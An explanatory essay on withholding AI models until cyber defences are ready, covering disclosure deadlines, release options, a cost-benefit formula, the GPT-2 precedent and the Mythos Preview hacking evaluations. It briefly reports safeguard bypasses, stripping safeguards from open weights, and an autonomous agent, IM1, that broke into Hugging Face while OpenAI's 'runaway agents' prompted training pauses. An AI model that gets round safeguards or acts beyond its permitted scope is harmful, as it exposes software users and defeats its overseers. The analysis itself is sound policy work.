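# Withholding AI systems from broad release until defences are ready: the argument and the cybersecurity case

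## Background: software flaws and the ways to release a model

Withholding an AI system means keeping a finished model from broad release, in which anyone could sign up for it or download it. The hold may last a few weeks or have no end date, and selected users may get the model in the meantime. In an early case in 2019, OpenAI at first released only a weaker version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared that larger versions would flood the world with plausible misinformation. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* judges that fear overblown in hindsight. By 2026 the main worry was cybersecurity. Developers had trained models that find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them. This skill is dual use, meaning it helps both the people who repair software and the people who break into it. Repairs take time, so a developer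 that gives the model to everyone at once may help intruders exploit flaws that nobody has fixed yet. How serious this risk is depends on how repairs reach users and how much control a developer keeps under each way of releasing a model.

### One flaw, from discovery to the last update

In an invented example, a few volunteers maintain free software that opens image files, and companies have built it into a web browser, a photo app and the workstations hospitals use to view X-rays. An image file can include a caption. The software sets aside room for 256 characters, reads the caption's length from the file, and copies that many characters into the space without checking whether the length exceeds 256. A longer caption overwrites neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the next instruction the computer will carry out.

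The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not allow. On its own, it may only crash the program. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses the vulnerability, and writing one takes further skill. Here the attacker has to craft a caption that replaces the stored address with one leading to the attacker's own instructions, then get past the protections modern systems have against this old technique. Anyone who then opens the picture runs the attacker's program.

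The missing check is a zero-day flaw until the volunteers fix it, whether or not they know about it. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to fix the flaw. Criminals and intelligence services pay well for zero-days because no update exists that would stop an attack.

If a security researcher who finds the flaw publishes it at once, the news warns users but also shows attackers what to exploit. If the researcher says nothing, the next person to find it may be less scrupulous. Researchers therefore usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker privately, allow a fixed time for repair, usually 90 days, and then publish the details. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for zero-days, sets out detailed rules in its *90+30 policy*. The maker has 90 days to offer users a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. If the maker meets the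 deadline, the team waits 30 more days before publishing the details. Otherwise, the team publishes them on day 90, though a maker who is nearly done can ask for another 14 days. When attackers are already using the flaw against real people, the deadline is seven days instead of 90. The deadline is not legally binding, but it works because the maker knows that the details will be published.

Suppose the researcher follows these rules and the volunteers finish their patch on day 62. The patch is one line of code that rejects captions longer than 256 characters. It protects only those who install it, and other companies first have to add it to their products. The browser's maker adopts the new version within three days and updates its users overnight. The photo app follows on day 80. The researcher publishes the details on day 92. The company that makes the X-ray workstations has to test every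 change before shipping it, and a technician updates the last hospital machine on day 290, so that machine stays vulnerable for more than seven months after the patch is finished. An attacker doesn't have to wait until day 92 to find the flaw, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the volunteers added a check.

Project Zero added its extra 30 days to give users time to install the patch (Willis, 2021). Under its 2020 trial rules, the team had published the details 90 days after reporting a flaw. Updating can take days or weeks in complex corporate networks, according to The Record's *Google's Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure rules to add patch cushion*. In the invented case, 30 days is ample for the browser but doesn't help the hospital. The team has since begun giving earlier warning. In a trial that Willis (2025) announced, it names the maker, the affected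 product and the date the deadline expires about a week after reporting a flaw, but withholds the technical details. Google applies the same trial to Big Sleep, its AI system for finding vulnerabilities.

Coordinated disclosure developed around people who find flaws one at a time and can decide when to reveal them. When a model can find hundreds of flaws, the question becomes when to release the model rather than when to disclose each flaw. Building on economic work about the best length of a disclosure delay, Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares giving chosen defenders early access to a model with setting a disclosure deadline. The risk that someone else finds the same flaw corresponds to the risk that an adversary obtains an equivalent model, and the software maker's patch corresponds to whatever protection the defenders manage to put in place.

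### From internal use to open weights

A model consists of its weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. In most forms of release, the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners operate, and users send requests and receive answers. This arrangement gives the developer nearly all of its control over the model after release.

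The narrowest option is internal use. The developer can record everything the model does, decide which employees may use it, and switch it off, provided nobody steals the weights. But a model used only internally can still harm outsiders. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's investigation, which Commey summarises, identified IM1 as the main driver. OpenAI had never released this research model and was running it with reduced safeguards in a test of hacking ability.

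A developer can also limit access to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. The launch page, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. They reach the model through Anthropic's own service or those of large cloud companies, so Anthropic can cut a partner off. Google attaches detailed conditions to its Fairwind Program for cyber defenders. According to Diario TI's *Google presenta Gemini 4 Carbon y lo reserva primero a defensores*, members must use phishing-resistant logins, log each employee's use and carry out background checks, and they may not share their access or create malware. Google has more than 650 partners in the program to monitor. A partner that loses access to a model still keeps its knowledge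 of any flaws it has found and any exploits it has written.

In a defender-first release, the developer gives partners access to a model before an intended public launch. The defenders' head start is the period in which they have the capability and attackers do not.

Under trusted access, users get a more capable or less restricted model by proving who they are and what they do, instead of being chosen for an invitation list. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" reads the same whether it comes from the code's owner or an attacker, so the developer cannot decide whether to help from the wording alone. OpenAI later added tiers, and its *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes the two that existed by August 2026. Daybreak Blue offers general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work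 such as code review and malware analysis. Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for security research, including work on exploits. The developer can monitor traffic, limit each tier and close accounts. Trusted access relies heavily on the identity check, though, and an intruder who steals a verified user's login has that user's privileges until someone notices.

A public hosted service does little to check who its users are, so the developer relies mainly on safeguards. It trains the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as requests for help stealing passwords, and runs classifiers, which are automated filters that look for signs of misuse in what users send and receive. The developer can quickly tighten these filters, ban users or withdraw the model, but users can probe the filters for gaps. Users also have to let the provider see their material, which a company dealing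 with a break-in may not want to do.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it unobserved, and no one can recall the copies. The safeguards trained into the model stay on by default, but a skilled user can remove them. Commey argues that they still have some value because they deter casual misuse. Open weights also let users inspect and adapt the model and keep sensitive data on their own machines. A model that anyone can download can still be hard to run. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips to run it.

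Developers often move a model along this range. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted access on September 30, 2026 and opened it to developers on October 13. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service for eleven days before publishing the weights. Developers can also tighten access to a hosted model, which annoys customers, but they cannot recall weights once they have published them.

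### Refusing, pausing and silent internal use

Withholding a model removes its harmless uses too, whereas a model that refuses some requests is still available for everything else. Both measures can block the same capability, as OpenAI's autumn models show. OpenAI reserves GPT-6 Cyber for vetted customers. It completed 95% of the tasks on RemoteExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, while GPT-6 Astra, used through Daybreak Blue, refused all of them, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Astra's zero reflects its safeguards and is little evidence of its ability. On ExploitGym, which measures how well a model turns vulnerabilities into exploits, Astra scored 42.4% against GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5%, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. Refusals protect only as long as the safeguards recognise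 the request. Withholding avoids that weakness, but it works only as long as nobody steals the model or builds its equal.

Pausing training delays a model that does not exist yet, but does not change who can use finished models. News coverage has confused pausing training with withholding a release, most visibly on November 30, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced both kinds of measure in one essay. Anthropic had withheld new frontier models from general release until its misuse classifiers improved. It had also postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported the six weeks as a delay to the public release. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails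 in new essay*, and the Associated Press report in WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported them as a delay to pretraining. The passage on releases that Johnson quotes supports the latter account, since it makes release depend on a condition and gives no date. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, aims to slow development and calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI also suspended training of its strongest models twice in 2026 after incidents with runaway agents, and resumed in October with the models cut off from the internet.

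A developer may also use a finished model internally and tell nobody, which to outsiders looks the same as having no model. A developer that openly withholds a model gives a reason that critics can dispute and a warning that defenders can act on. A developer that stays silent gives neither, and its motive may be purely commercial. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, Understanding AI raised the prospect that companies would routinely keep their best models for themselves. Anthropic's first Claude is a borderline case. The company finished it in the summer of 2022 and kept it for internal safety testing because Amodei feared setting off a race between companies, as TIME's *Inside Anthropic* recounts. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. The motive was the same as in withholding, but the plan did not include preparing anyone outside the company.

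### Timeline

- **2019:** OpenAI announced GPT-2 and published its largest weights 264 days later.
- **February 5, 2026:** OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot scheme.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to some 50 organisations and declined to release it generally.
- **June 2026:** The month brought Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a US export order, and the end of a hold on Mythos that had run since February, by Amodei's dates in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.
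- **July 27, 2026:** Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.
- **August 2026:** OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model after it reached critical hacking abilities in testing, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) noted.
- **October 28, 2026:** Google unveiled Gemini 4 Carbon and opened it first to a subset of cyber defenders, Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026) reported.
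- **November 5, 2026:** OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers and rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, one step above its predecessor, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.
- **November 30, 2026:** Amodei announced Anthropic's hold on new general releases and its delay in pretraining.

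## The argument for withholding, set out in premises

When Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, its security researchers defended the decision as a matter of timing. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, expected language models to favour defenders in the long run, because defenders will use them to fix bugs before new code ships. In the short term, attackers could come out ahead if developers release such models carelessly. A limited first release would let the makers of important software start repairs before similar models spread. Understanding AI calls the general approach defensive acceleration and notes that people had proposed it well before Mythos. A developer that wants to justify shutting everyone else out on these grounds has to rely on seven premises:

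1. The model gives attackers a large capability that they did not have before.
2. If attackers and defenders get the model at the same time, attackers gain first.
3. The safeguards on a public version are not yet good enough to stop attackers from using the capability.
4. Withholding the model delays the people who would do harm with it.
5. Defenders use the time to make attacks harder.
6. What people lose by waiting is less than the harm that waiting avoids.
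7. The party that decides is entitled to make this choice for others, and fit to make it well.

The argument needs premises 1 to 4 and premise 6. If attackers gain nothing new, if defenders keep pace with them, or if safeguards block misuse, a public release does little harm and there is no reason to delay it. If the people who would do harm already have an equivalent model, withholding this one does not stop them. The decision to withhold depends on the comparison in premise 6.

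Premise 5 is easier to replace, because even if defenders do nothing, the developer may use the time to build better safeguards. But if nobody uses the time, the hold may only postpone the harm. Premise 7 supports a separate conclusion, since someone could agree that waiting is better than releasing and still deny that a private company has the right to impose the wait.

### Four kinds of preparation

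Most of these premises compare a model with the state of the world on a given date, so the same model can be too risky in April and acceptable in June. Anthropic's own decisions roughly followed this course. In April, it had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted users eventually to deploy models of that class at scale, once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company believed its new guardrails made Fable 5 safe enough, while the related Mythos 5 stayed with vetted users. Fable 5 was newer than Mythos Preview, so Anthropic had changed its decision about a class of models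 rather than about a single model.

Others disputed that anything important had changed. The AI critic Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, complained that Anthropic had tacked on some guardrails and pushed the model out the door. Three days after the launch, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to switch both off for every customer to comply. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to do more to detect risks, to cooperate on new releases and to report malicious activity, according to The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*, and access began to return on July 1.

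Part of the difficulty is that "ready" can refer to four different things: software, safeguards, knowledge of the model, and institutions.

Preparing software means finding the flaws, writing patches and getting users to install them. Finding the flaws is the fastest step. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's roughly 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about two months. But when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, over 99% of the flaws its own researchers had found were still unpatched, partly because people checked the reports before passing them on, to avoid swamping the volunteers who maintain much of the code.

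Safeguards need testing with real users. Anthropic planned to launch its new safeguards with an upcoming Opus model, which posed less risk than Mythos Preview, and to refine them on that model.

Knowledge of the model matters because developers do not fully choose what it can do. Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from explicit training, so Anthropic had to discover it by testing. Defenders also have to learn how to use such a model, and Carlini and colleagues advised those without access to start practising on weaker public models.

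Institutions are the rules and organisations that make all this routine. Anthropic listed practices that may have to change, including vulnerability disclosure, software updates and standards for regulated industries. It also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects of this kind.

These preparations can partly substitute for one another. A developer can offer a hosted model while much of the world's software is still unpatched, provided the safeguards hold, as Anthropic in effect did in June. A developer that publishes weights cannot rely on safeguards, because users can remove them, so the software itself has to be ready. A developer that calls the world unprepared should therefore name what is missing and how it will know when the work is done. Some people now doubt that any such condition can be met. In November 2026, Axios reported that many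 employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' unreleased models could be safely released, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026). That view is an argument for withholding models permanently, which premise 5 does little to support.

### A formula for the value of waiting

A simple sum shows how the premises combine:

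Net value of waiting T months = T·p·h + R − T·b − c

| Term | Meaning | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| h | Harm per month if the model goes public before others have prepared | 1, 2 and 3 |
| p | Share of that harm that withholding stops | 4 |
| R | Later harm removed by patches that defenders make during the hold | 5 |
| b | Benefit lost per month of waiting | 6 |
| c | Other costs of the hold | 6 |

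Premise 6 holds when the total is above zero. Premise 7 has no term in that total, but it matters a great deal who estimates the terms. Anthropic built Mythos Preview, ran the tests and stands to benefit if people think the model is far ahead of its rivals, as Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* pointed out.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a developer could withhold a system for two months (T = 2). Releasing it before defences are ready would do 10 units of harm a month (h = 10), and withholding it would prevent 60% of that harm (p = 0.6). Patches made in the meantime would prevent 20 units of later harm (R = 20), but the public would lose 3 units of benefit a month (b = 3). Over the two months, withholding would prevent 12 units of harm and the public would lose 6 units of benefit. Including the 20 units of later harm prevented, the net value is 26 −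 c, so withholding is worthwhile unless the other losses, c, exceed 26 units.

Now suppose most attackers have another model that is nearly as good, so p is only 0.1, and defenders patch nothing, so R is 0. The hold prevents 2 units of harm but still brings a loss of 6, so its net value is −4 − c, which is negative even if c is 0. The model is equally dangerous in both cases, with h at 10, so evidence that a model is dangerous is not enough to decide whether to withhold it. The developer also needs to know what attackers can get elsewhere and what defenders will do with the time.

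R includes only the protection that exists because defenders had the model first. It is easy to overstate, because defenders would also find and patch flaws after a public release, when many more of them would have the model.

The first term, T·p·h, also rests on the assumption that harm continues at a steady rate for as long as the model is public, so that each month of delay prevents a month of harm. Harm may instead come in a burst, as attackers exploit whatever is unpatched and then run out of easy targets. In that case, delay alone only postpones the burst, and nearly all the value of waiting comes from R.

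If the numbers stay fixed, waiting can also remain worthwhile forever under the formula. In the first example, each extra month prevents 6 units of harm and loses 3 units of benefit, even without any new patches. In practice, p falls as rivals catch up, and better safeguards or patched software lower h. Once p falls below 0.3 in this example, another month is worth waiting only if defenders are still making enough important repairs. A developer therefore has to redo the calculation during the hold.

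### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A developer cannot take back model weights once it has published them, and users can go on sharing copies over its objections, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). If it holds the model back and later decides it has waited too long, it can still release it. This asymmetry gives a cautious developer a reason to wait even when release looks like the better option.

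Another invented example shows why. Suppose publishing a model's weights has a 90% chance of bringing a gain of 10 and a 10% chance of bringing a loss of 50. Publishing now is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average. Suppose also that two months of testing would reveal which case is real, but would reduce the outcome by 2 either way. The developer could then publish only in the good case, so waiting would be worth 9 − 2 = 7 on average.

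The asymmetry is much weaker for a hosted model. If the developer could detect harm and switch the service off after losing 5 rather than 50, releasing immediately would be worth 9 − 0.5 = 8.5, more than waiting. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 in June showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours. But users keep any exploits they have already written, so even a hosted release is only partly reversible.

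Delay can also do permanent damage. If a hospital suffers a break-in because it lacked a better defensive tool, it does not get its data back when the hold ends. Commey's model of release decisions includes a separate one-time loss for irreversible harm, and Commey notes that restricted access can cause such losses too, for example if someone breaks into the provider or a government captures it for political ends. The developer also does not always choose when a delay ends. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that in 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

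A developer also can't use irreversibility to decide when to stop waiting. Weights released next year will be just as impossible to recall as weights released today, so a developer that relies on this point alone will never publish them.

### GPT-2, the first prominent case

Most commentators cite OpenAI's treatment of GPT-2 in 2019 as the precedent. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on eight million web pages to predict the next word. It could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs. But even on familiar subjects, only about half its samples were reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

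OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse and fake posts on social media, and mass-produced spam and phishing. On February 14, OpenAI released a much smaller version of the model but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the training data. The company called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the issue. Press coverage was less tentative, and The Next Web described many reports that day about an AI too dangerous to release.

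OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps over nine months. The first version had 124 million parameters, about 8% of the full size. In May, OpenAI published a version with 355 million, having concluded that many others could already train something similar. It began calling the approach "staged release" and gave partners the larger versions to study. In August it published a version with 774 million parameters. By then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times the size of the original. The full model followed in November. Others had released larger models since August, but OpenAI completed the sequence anyway to give future developers a full test case to learn from.

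*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the plan as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI and outside researchers did some of this work. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected the GPT-2 samples. In a later survey, readers gave the full model 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the next smaller version 6.72. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but estimated that a detector in everyday use would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

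OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November, which is the main reason many now call the fear overblown. The Indian Express' *Mythos shock* uses almost that word, and Mint adds that a series of far more powerful models followed without a catastrophe. The hold explains little of this calm, because several other groups had equivalent models within six months. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the engineer Chip Huyen objected at the time that the work was easy to replicate. In the formula, h, p and b were all small. The value of b was small because programmers could already build on the smaller versions, and one company made a code-completion tool.

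The verdict applies to GPT-2 as it was, whose text was too erratic to be much use to propagandists. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as such models became more reliable. Jack Clark, who had explained the decision to the press as OpenAI's policy director, later became wary of hastily giving governments new powers. He still supported the 2019 recommendation that governments monitor what AI systems can do (Willison, 2024).

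### Marginal risk

People could write fake news and spam long before GPT-2. A release decision should be based on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. In the formula, this is p·h, the part of the monthly harm that would not happen without the release.

Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a six-step procedure for models with open weights. The analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, and then establishes how much of this harm already occurs and which defences already exist. The fourth and fifth steps are to look for evidence that the model adds to the risk and to assess how easily new defences could counter the added risk. The last step is to state the assumptions and uncertainties. The team checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six of them incomplete.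 Those six might still be right about the danger, but they did not show on their own that open models had increased it.

One of the team's two worked examples was the automated search for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. Defenders used the same tools, paid outsiders to report bugs, and layered their protections so that one flaw would not expose everything. The team knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open models, and it judged the marginal risk low. That judgment assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

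That was in February 2024. Anyone who argues for withholding a model in 2026 is claiming that the assumption about the balance has failed, or soon will. The test is still useful, and sceptics of Mythos Preview have applied it. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, pointed out that Anthropic's earlier public model, Opus 4.6, had already found over 500 serious unknown flaws, and that it scored 66.6% on a well-known security test, compared with 83.1% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic made a similar argument against the government's order in June. It said that the bypass it had seen demonstrated exposed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass.

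Newport's comparison covers finding flaws better than it covers exploiting them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, which Opus 4.6 had almost always failed to do when working alone. A marginal-risk estimate can be high or low depending on which of these skills the analyst measures and which baseline they use. If analysts compare each new model only with the one before it, a long series of small increases in risk may never look alarming, even when the total is large.

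Low marginal risk is a reason to release a model, but high marginal risk alone is not enough reason to withhold it. That decision also depends on the benefits of release (b in the formula) and the downsides of withholding it (c), which Kapoor and colleagues say their procedure does not weigh.

### Does the GPT-2 verdict carry over?

Marcus treats GPT-2 and Mythos as the same routine, in which a company announces a danger, enjoys the attention and then sells the product. The commercial motive is real in both cases. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, agrees that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but thinks the caution is justified this time. Because companies have a motive to exaggerate, their claims should be checked against outside evidence, and in 2026 there was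 some. British government testers at the AI Security Institute rated Mythos a step up from its predecessors in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Google, a direct competitor of Anthropic, joined Project Glasswing to use the model for defence.

A fake article does damage only if it reaches people and persuades them, and writing it was never the hard part. Writing a working exploit, however, has been hard, and the shortage of people who can do it has protected much badly defended software. A model that supplies this skill removes an obstacle to attacks. Claims that a model has this skill are also easier to check, because testers can run the exploit and see whether it works.

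Time to prepare is also more useful in cybersecurity than it was for GPT-2, when nine months produced some useful studies and a detector that was not accurate enough to use alone. There is no lasting fix for readers' susceptibility to persuasive text, but software makers can permanently remove a flaw from every machine that gets the update, so R can be large.

Some of the evidence for alarm also suggests that the marginal risk from releasing Mythos Preview is lower than it appears. Willison quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, who said that AI-written bug reports had suddenly changed from junk to real findings about a month earlier. Maintainers across open-source projects were seeing the same change, which began before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Models that were already available, including to attackers, can probably explain much of the change.

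The most relevant part of the GPT-2 story is how quickly others replicated the model. In April 2026, Anthropic predicted that abilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. The 2019 precedent is therefore weak evidence against the claim that Mythos-class models are dangerous, but better evidence against assuming that one company's restraint will delay attackers for long.

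## Do the models give attackers a large new capability?

Premise 1 is about how much a model adds to attackers' existing abilities, so a high score on a hacking test supports only part of it. The model must also be able to hack software that people actually use. For Claude Mythos Preview, the evidence comes from Anthropic, a British government institute and a few outside companies. A growing record also shows what attackers have done with the models they could get.

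### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's clearest comparison used the web browser Firefox. Its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs JavaScript, the programming language of interactive web pages. Mozilla, the browser's maker, fixed them all in version 148. When Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try to turn those flaws into working exploits for version 147, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it wrote a working exploit 181 times and got partway another 29 times.

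The flaws and the task were the same, so the difference is hard to attribute to anything but the model. These exploits would not have taken over a user's computer, though. Anthropic ran them against a stand-in for one part of Firefox, without the sandbox that confines an intruder in the real browser. The experiment also tested only exploit writing, because the models started from flaws Opus 4.6 had already found. Carlini and colleagues do not give the exact number of attempts, so the counts show a very large jump, but a precise success rate cannot be calculated.

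In a broader test, Anthropic ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. It graded the worst crash from each run on a five-step scale, from a simple crash to complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and no higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step on ten programs, all fully patched. Ten successes in 7,000 is a low rate, but a single widely used program can be enough for an attacker.

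Anthropic also looked for flaws that nobody knew about, since a model cannot have memorised those from its training data. The most famous find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used to run firewalls. Anyone who can reach an affected machine over the network can crash it, and repeated crashes could bring down a company's network, but the flaw doesn't let an intruder in. Anthropic ran the search a thousand times for under $20,000 in total, and this was the most serious of several dozen findings. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

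A flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, is better evidence of danger. Mythos Preview found the 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gives a stranger on the internet complete control of certain servers. No person helped after the first instruction. An outside company had already shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw with a person guiding it, so the new model's advance in this case was working without that guidance. The target was also unusually easy to attack, because several protections that would normally block such an attack did not apply.

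Mythos Preview was less successful against Linux. It found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but even after several thousand scans it could not exploit any of them, because other layers of protection blocked it. It did better at attacks that start from an ordinary account on the machine. Anthropic gave it 100 known Linux flaws, and it picked out 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. Carlini and colleagues describe two of these exploits, which each took a day or less and cost under $1,000 and under $2,000. Both depend on a setting that is turned off on most well-secured machines.

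The claim that people without security training can get working exploits from Mythos Preview has the most obvious bearing on ordinary criminals, but it has the least support. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model one evening to find a way to run code on a remote machine, and by morning they had a complete, working exploit. Carlini and colleagues do not say how many engineers tried this, how often it failed or what the targets were. Engineers at an AI company are also used to working with AI agents. The anecdote is still plausible. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues much the same about AI agents in general, noting that they can write and run scripts on demand, although some non-technical users may find even installing them daunting.

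In April, outsiders could check little of this because Anthropic kept the details of unpatched flaws secret. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports, which let anyone confirm later that it had those reports at the time, but don't show whether the reports are any good. But Anthropic paid outside contractors to review 198 of the model's reports on flaws, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases.

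### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Outside reviewers have largely confirmed the jump in exploit writing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. This roughly quantifies premise 1. On the earlier trend, the best models would have reached the same level around November 2026. The later Mythos 5 was modestly ahead of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 on its cyber tests.

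It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also a leap in finding flaws. Project Glasswing's partners published many more flaws after they got the model, but they also got up to $100 million in credits to spend on searching, which Epoch AI points out may explain much of the rise. AISLE, a security startup, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but recognising a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one.

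The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI scanners on their code. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was more advanced than the earlier tools. By contrast, ten experts at XBOW, a company that sells simulated attacks, found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could read the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The two results are compatible, because curl may have had few flaws left to find, while less thoroughly searched software would leave more room for a better model to find them.

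The jump in exploit writing matters more for premise 1 than the ability to find flaws, because public models could already find many serious flaws and attackers gain little from a flaw they cannot exploit.

### The British government's tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran two kinds of test on Mythos Preview. The first used capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025 no model could complete the institute's expert-level tasks, and Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Some later papers give 68.6%, which the institute published on April 30 in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The institute did not explain the change in its later post on the pace of progress. A newer version of Mythos Preview is probably not the reason, because the one that the institute received after its first evaluation did better on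 its tests. The difference is under five percentage points and does not affect premise 1.

These tasks test skills one at a time, but a real intrusion combines many in sequence. The institute therefore built The Last Ones, a cyber range, or simulated computer network, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the aim as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimated in April that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it, up from 14 in its earlier paper.

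Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6, a gain that looks modest next to the Firefox result. The number of complete attacks matters more than the average, because an attacker who stops at step 16 does not get the data.

Earlier models had been improving quickly too. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that the average number of steps completed on this range rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 (February 2026), both with a budget of 10 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the budget to 100 million improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running the model, so an attacker can buy some of the ability. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?*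 (2026) cites Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which put the cost of a full attempt at a simulated company attack at about £65 with the best models of early 2026.

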